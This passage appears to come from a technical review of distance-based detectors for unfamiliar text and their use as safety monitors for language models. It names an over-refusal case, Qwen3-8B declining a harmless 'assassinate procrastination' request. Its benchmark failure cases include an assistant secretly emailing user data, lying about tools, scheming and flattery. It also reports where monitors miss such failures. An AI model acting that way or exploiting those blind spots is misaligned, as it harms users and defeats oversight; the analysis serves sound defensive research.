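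Greater sparsity could either raise or lower the subspace residual. Suppose familiar two-entry vectors vary along the diagonal, where both entries are equal. The sparse vector (1, 0) then has a residual of 0.71. If they vary along the first axis instead, its residual is zero and it looks familiar. Rotating all the vectors together can change their sparsity but leaves every residual the same, so neither quantity determines the other.

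### Recent tests with matched lengths

Work on newer models suggests that the choice of vectors matters more than the complexity of the detector. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared anomaly detectors on vectors from Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OpenAI's text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search and comparison. The results depended largely on the quality of the vectors, and deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbours.

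Even with good vectors, a distance score may not work. Saghir tested five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 families, each with up to four billion parameters. He used nine numbers to summarise how each text's representation changes from layer to layer, and a Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual those numbers were. To control for length, he sorted the texts into groups of similar length and drew equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar texts from each group.

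Text length strongly affected the results. With ordinary text messages as the familiar data and spam as the unfamiliar data, one existing detector, adapted to input texts, fell from an AUROC of 0.919 to 0.530 after the two groups were matched by length. Another adapted detector rose from 0.528 to 0.805. The matched groups contain only part of the original texts, so some of these changes may come from the selection.

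Even when texts were matched for length, some rankings were reversed. With ordinary tweets as the familiar text and ironic tweets as the unfamiliar text, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.435. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same nine numbers reached 0.614, so the numbers contained useful information.

The cause lies in the spread of the unfamiliar group. Its average squared distance from the familiar mean has two parts:

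average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

If familiar texts have mean 0 and variance 1 along a line, their average squared distance from that mean is 1. For an unfamiliar group with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, the average squared distance from the familiar mean is 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5. The group's centre is shifted, but its members are on average closer to the familiar mean than the familiar texts are. Saghir found this pattern in the ironic tweets.

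He then artificially changed the spread while keeping the centres fixed. On a set of tweets where the ranking had been backwards, widening the unfamiliar group to match the familiar one raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. On spam, where the unfamiliar group was wider, matching the spreads lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment needs labels for the unfamiliar texts, so it can be used to diagnose the problem but not to fix it.

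Such reversals are not typical. In ten further comparisons, five AUROCs were clearly above chance and none was clearly below it. But a compact group inside a broad familiar set could plausibly explain other failures, such as the below-chance result for 4chan posts when the whole Pile was the familiar data.

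## Tests on harmful prompts, hallucination and other safety tasks

Several recent studies use distance scores, or scores inspired by neural collapse, to look for harmful requests, misbehaving models and wrong answers, although none of these is the same as unfamiliar text. The scores can catch failures that trained safety classifiers miss, but they also flag harmless text and overlook harmful text that resembles the familiar data. All the results below come from benchmarks and controlled experiments, not from deployed systems.

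### Unfamiliar and unsafe text

Harmless requests can be rare or look suspicious. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) gives examples of harmless prompts that read like attacks. In one, a programmer pastes a settings file full of lines that begin with "Ignore" and asks whether it needs another entry. In another, an employee tells a chatbot to ignore most of the earlier prompts, then asks whether a taxi fare can go on an expense claim.

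Harmful conversations can also look ordinary. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which a user asks whether 17 is a prime number. The assistant emails the user's data to someone else without mentioning it, then answers the question correctly.

A detector of unfamiliar text works as a safety detector only if harmful texts tend to differ from the familiar data and harmless texts do not. This depends on which texts the builder chose as familiar.

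### Trust The Typical

Most safety classifiers learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) instead model only acceptable prompts and flag whatever departs from them. Their method, T3, uses about 40,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three collections of instructions and helpful answers.

T3 turns each text into three vectors, one from each of three sentence-embedding models, which are trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* (2026) also finds that such models suit distance-based detection. T3 does not fine-tune its models on safety labels, so it avoids the damage that such training can do to a detector.

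The score compares neighbourhoods. Around each safe reference text, T3 draws a ball that just reaches the text's k-th nearest reference text. Around each new text, it draws a ball that reaches the k-th nearest other text in the batch under test. It then computes four numbers per embedding model:

- **Density** is the number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by k times the number of reference texts.
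- **Precision** is 1 if at least one reference ball contains the new text, and 0 otherwise.
- **Recall** is the share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball.
- **Coverage** is 1 if that ball contains any reference text, and 0 otherwise.

This gives 12 numbers per text. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, fitted only to safe texts, turns these 12 numbers into a single score.

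Recall and coverage depend on which other texts are in the batch. Suppose the reference texts lie at 1, 2, ..., 10 on a line, k is 1, and a harmful text lies at 14. No reference ball reaches it, so density and precision are zero. If the nearest other text in the batch is also harmful and lies at 14.5, the ball around the text at 14 has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference text, so recall and coverage are zero too. If the nearest other text is instead an ordinary one at 9.5, the radius is 4.5 and the ball contains the reference text at 10, so coverage is 1, as it would be for ordinary text. Harmful texts may therefore be easier to detect when a benchmark tests many similar ones together than when a single one appears among ordinary requests.

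Ganguly and colleagues report the share of safe prompts that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. This measure is the reverse of the usual FPR95. The table shows this false-alarm rate for T3 with the one-class support vector machine and for three competitors. PolyGuard and DuoGuard are trained safety classifiers, and Perspective API is a commercial service that rates toxicity.

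| Harmful texts | T3, AUROC | T3, false alarms | PolyGuard | DuoGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 53.2% | 75.2% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 3.5% | 22.2% | 61.7% | 10.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 54.5% | 67.4% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
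| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.862 | 45.4% | 72.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% | 64.5% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 84.3% |

T3 did very well on offensive language and hate speech but much less well on several sets of harmful requests. Its advantage is also smaller than Ganguly and colleagues' summary suggests. They report a 37-fold reduction in the false-alarm rate over the best baseline on OffensEval, but that is relative to DuoGuard. Perspective API had the lowest false-alarm rate of the competitors there, and the reduction relative to it is about 26-fold. The reduction is threefold on the Davidson set, and Perspective API did slightly better than T3 on CivilComments.

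Some trained classifiers have a false-alarm rate of 100% in these tests, but this overstates how poorly they perform. Llama Guard, for example, normally answers only "safe" or "unsafe". If it catches fewer than 95% of the harmful texts, the only threshold that catches 95% of them flags every text. When Ganguly and colleagues instead used the probabilities a small Llama Guard model gave to its answers, its false-alarm rate on HarmBench fell from 100% to 36%, well below T3's rate.

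A larger problem is that the safe and harmful texts come from different datasets. The safe ones are held-out instructions from T3's own sources, while many of the hate-speech examples are tweets. A detector that only distinguished tweets from instructions would score very well without recognising hate. The tests on workplace and programming policies have the same weakness. T3 reached an AUROC above 0.99 on violations in both areas, but a harmless question about staff management might also lie far from general instructions. Adding harmless texts from the same sources as the harmful ones would show whether T3 detects harm or only differences in source and topic.

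The multilingual results need the same control. T3 detected toxic prompts in 14 languages with an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982, although its safe data were English. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful text produces a similar geometric pattern in every language. A detector that flagged all text in other languages would do equally well on the non-English prompts, so testing their conclusion requires harmless prompts in those languages.

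Ganguly and colleagues did take safe and harmful examples from the same source in one test, using HH-RLHF, a collection of paired answers in which people preferred one to the other. With the preferred answers as safe data and the rejected ones as harmful, T3 and every other method had an AUROC of about 0.5. This was a very hard test, since the paired answers were often nearly identical and some of the preferred ones contained profanity. But it shows, as Ganguly and colleagues also conclude, that T3 can only be as good as its safe examples. With clean safe data, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests reworded to look harmless.

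Simpler distance scores gave very mixed results. In one comparison of 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.733 for Euclidean distance. But on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, an adapted version of ViM scored 0.144 and the relative Mahalanobis score 0.387, both worse than chance. This may be because short, similar requests form a compact group in the middle of a broad collection of safe prompts, a pattern Saghir found in ironic tweets.

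Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, and used it to check answers every 20 tokens as the model wrote them. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. They take this as evidence that T3 is ready for production, but the test did not measure how many alerts were correct on real traffic.

### Misbehaviour that a safety classifier has not seen

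It is hard to test whether a safety classifier can handle new kinds of failure, because published classifiers have already learned from large and often undisclosed safety datasets. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations and checked that it contained almost no examples of the failures they planned to test. Their benchmark, MOOD, has seven test sets, each with a different kind of failure. It is apparently the later version of a benchmark called MAAD, which reportedly found Mahalanobis distance on hidden states to be the strongest baseline overall. (*MAADBench* (2026), despite its name, is a separate benchmark about failures in groups of cooperating AI agents.)

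The classifier, or guard model, is a pretrained language model fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined it with two detectors of unfamiliar text. One measures perplexity under a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other is the label-free Mahalanobis distance from the last-layer hidden states of safe conversations. The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_unfamiliar(x)

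They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The table shows the share of failures detected with Gemma 2 9B when the threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Kind of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering disguised harmful requests | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
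| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming in the written reasoning | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Advice meant to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

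Mahalanobis distance improved the average for all six models tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points, and was the most useful single addition for five of them. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model combined with both detectors caught 36.7% of failures, slightly more than the 36.0% that a 32-billion-parameter guard model caught alone.

Still, the combined monitor missed more than half of the failures on average and nearly all of those involving tools or insecure code. The benefit of adding Mahalanobis distance also depends on the threshold. With Gemma 2 9B, it was 1.2 points at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and 12.2 points at 2%.

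Perplexity failed on the tool conversations partly because it averages over tokens. A lie about a failed function call may take up one sentence in a long, predictable exchange, whereas flattery affects many words.

The geometry of the guard model may explain the results for Mahalanobis distance. When Feng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of their largest Qwen2.5 guard model, the familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, as they would in a two-class classifier close to neural collapse. Compared with the guard model alone, the Mahalanobis score improved detection more for failures further from this line than for those near it, such as flattery. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had merged distinctions that did not matter for its training labels.

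Fine-tuning improved detection here, as it does for new classes, but only with the last token's vector, which the classifier was trained to use. With that vector, the average detection rate was 44.8% using the fine-tuned guard model and 39.4% using the original pretrained model. With vectors averaged over all tokens, both models gave 39.3%.

The figures are for detectors combined with the guard model, so this comparison does not isolate the quality of the hidden states. The rule for choosing λ gives little weight to a detector that ranks familiar unsafe conversations badly, even if it recognises new kinds of text well.

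### False alarms on harmless Swahili

Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili and counted how many their monitors flagged, a kind of control that T3's multilingual tests lack. The guard model alone flagged none. The share was 10.9% with perplexity and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis detector correctly flagged these conversations as unfamiliar, but because they were harmless, all of those alerts were false positives for a safety monitor.

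Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced false alarms to 7.6%, while detection of failures stayed at 44.8%. Twenty examples can have such a large effect if the reference data hardly vary in the direction that separates the two languages. Suppose the detector has 40,000 reference conversations with a variance of 0.0001 in that direction, and Swahili conversations lie at a distance of 1 along it. The direction then contributes 1/0.0001 = 10,000 to each Swahili conversation's squared distance. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data raises the variance by about 20/40,000, to 0.0006, and the contribution falls to about 1,700.

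The remedy works only for differences that someone has noticed and judged harmless. Another drawback is that it lowers the scores of harmful Swahili conversations as well as harmless ones. Feng and colleagues did not test the harmful ones.

### Models that misbehave without looking unusual

Some tests check whether a model is behaving abnormally on an input that looks normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) studies models trained to behave differently in certain circumstances. One of its detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance from trusted examples at each layer. None of its detectors worked across all models and tasks.

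*mad research update 2*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports a similarly discouraging result. On some datasets, a Llama model clearly showed the abnormal behaviour, but the detectors could not find it reliably. Two methods that were more complex and described the normal hidden states more flexibly performed only about as well as the Mahalanobis distance.

Labelled examples of unwanted behaviour can help detect it. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* trained classifiers on hidden states to recognise 18 signs of misbehaviour directly, instead of inferring misbehaviour from distance. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.935 on test conversations unlike the training ones. This result is not comparable with those from MOOD because the tests differ.

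### Hallucination as uncertainty about the next token

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) apply two detectors from image classification to generated answers, again treating each vocabulary token as a class. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination, even an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

One detector is NCI, the collapse-inspired score that measures how well a hidden state aligns with the weight vector of the predicted class. The other, fDBD, measures how far the hidden state z would have to move before the model preferred a different token. If ĉ is the token with the largest logit and c is an alternative, the distance to the boundary between them is

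D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)ᵀ z + b_ĉ − b_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

where w and b are the tokens' weight vectors and biases. A small distance means that the model was close to choosing another token.

Both scores needed changes to work on language models:

1. **The training mean.** Both scores use the mean hidden state of the training data, which is impractical to compute for a language model. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. If the output layer has no biases, this point is the origin.
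2. **The number of classes.** Averaging boundary distances over the whole vocabulary includes many tokens that make no sense in context. They keep only the k most likely alternatives and divide the average by the distance of z from the substitute mean.
3. **Whole answers.** They average the scores over all the tokens of an answer. A low average marks the answer as a likely hallucination.

They also drop NCI's separate term for vector length. With the mean at the origin, NCI is then the largest logit divided by the length of the hidden state. If two tokens have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hidden state (3, 1) has an NCI of 3/3.16 = 0.95 and an fDBD of 1.41/3.16 = 0.45. For (3, 2.5), where the model is nearly undecided, NCI falls to 0.77 and fDBD to 0.09.

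The table shows AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers. CSQA contains common-sense questions, GSM8K school mathematics problems, and AQuA algebra questions. The "best other method" is whichever of ten competing methods scored highest on each test. Three of the ten compare several generated answers.

| Model and test | Perplexity | Best other method | NCI | fDBD, selected k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
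| Llama 3.2 3B, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CSQA | 0.619 | 0.680 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AQuA | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

fDBD did best on all six tests, sharing first place with NCI on the last. Its lead over the best other method was between one and five points. AQuA has only 254 questions, so small differences there mean little. Both scores add less than 1 millisecond to the roughly 32 milliseconds that the Llama model takes per token, whereas methods that compare several answers must generate each one.

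The advantage held when the model chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. It also held on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where NCI reached 0.682 and perplexity 0.638. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

An AUROC around 0.75 is still modest, and a model can be confidently wrong, in which case its hidden states lie far from any boundary.

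These results provide little evidence about neural collapse in language models. fDBD does not depend on collapse and usually did better than NCI. Replacing the origin with a mean estimated from CSQA's training questions lowered NCI's AUROC from 0.661 to 0.628, below that of perplexity. The scores also do not measure whether a question is unfamiliar, because they do not compare it with familiar texts. They are closer to measures of confidence, which also did better than distance at finding bad summaries of articles from a familiar source.

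Distance from familiar hidden states may be a more direct sign of failure in robots. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses this distance to detect when a model that controls a robot is failing at a task. The paper compares alternatives on real-world tasks and recommends the Mahalanobis distance as a default because it is simple and needs no additional training.

### Base rates

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs while flagging 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs:

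- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts are correct, or about 1.8%. If one in ten unfamiliar inputs is also harmful, and the detector flags those as often as the rest, 9 alerts concern a harmful input, or fewer than 1 in 500.

The usual FPR95 is measured at the 5% false-alarm rate used in this example, so a detector with an excellent FPR95 can still raise many false alarms. AUROC doesn't show the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. At the same base rate, 4.5% of alerts would be correct with T3's best result in the table above (95% detection with 2.0% false alarms). For about half of the alerts to be correct at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

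False-alarm rates also depend on the kind of prompts users send. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a trained classifier of hidden states on seven sets of harmless prompts, using four language models. The classifier flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of prompts on average. It flagged none of the code or school mathematics prompts, but between 2.9% and 6.1% of Alpaca's general instructions. A company whose users ask mostly general questions would therefore see a higher false-alarm rate than the average.

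Checking an answer repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. A monitor that runs every 20 tokens checks a 400-token answer 20 times. If each check had a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, about 18% of harmless answers would trigger at least one alert. The real figure would be lower because successive checks see much of the same text, but the threshold still has to be set using the false-alarm rate for whole answers.

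*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* compares the hidden states of a batch of prompts with those of attack-free traffic. Testing prompts together can combine weak evidence from several attacks, although harmless prompts in the batch dilute that evidence.

Another option is to send alerts to a second check, as Ganguly and colleagues suggest for cases that depend on context. In the example, a second check that keeps 90% of the correct alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones would leave 81 correct alerts and about 250 false ones, so 24% would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. Qwen3-8B refused a harmless request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination", and a monitor that reads the model's hidden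 states flagged the same request, so adding the monitor to the model's own refusals would not have corrected the mistake.
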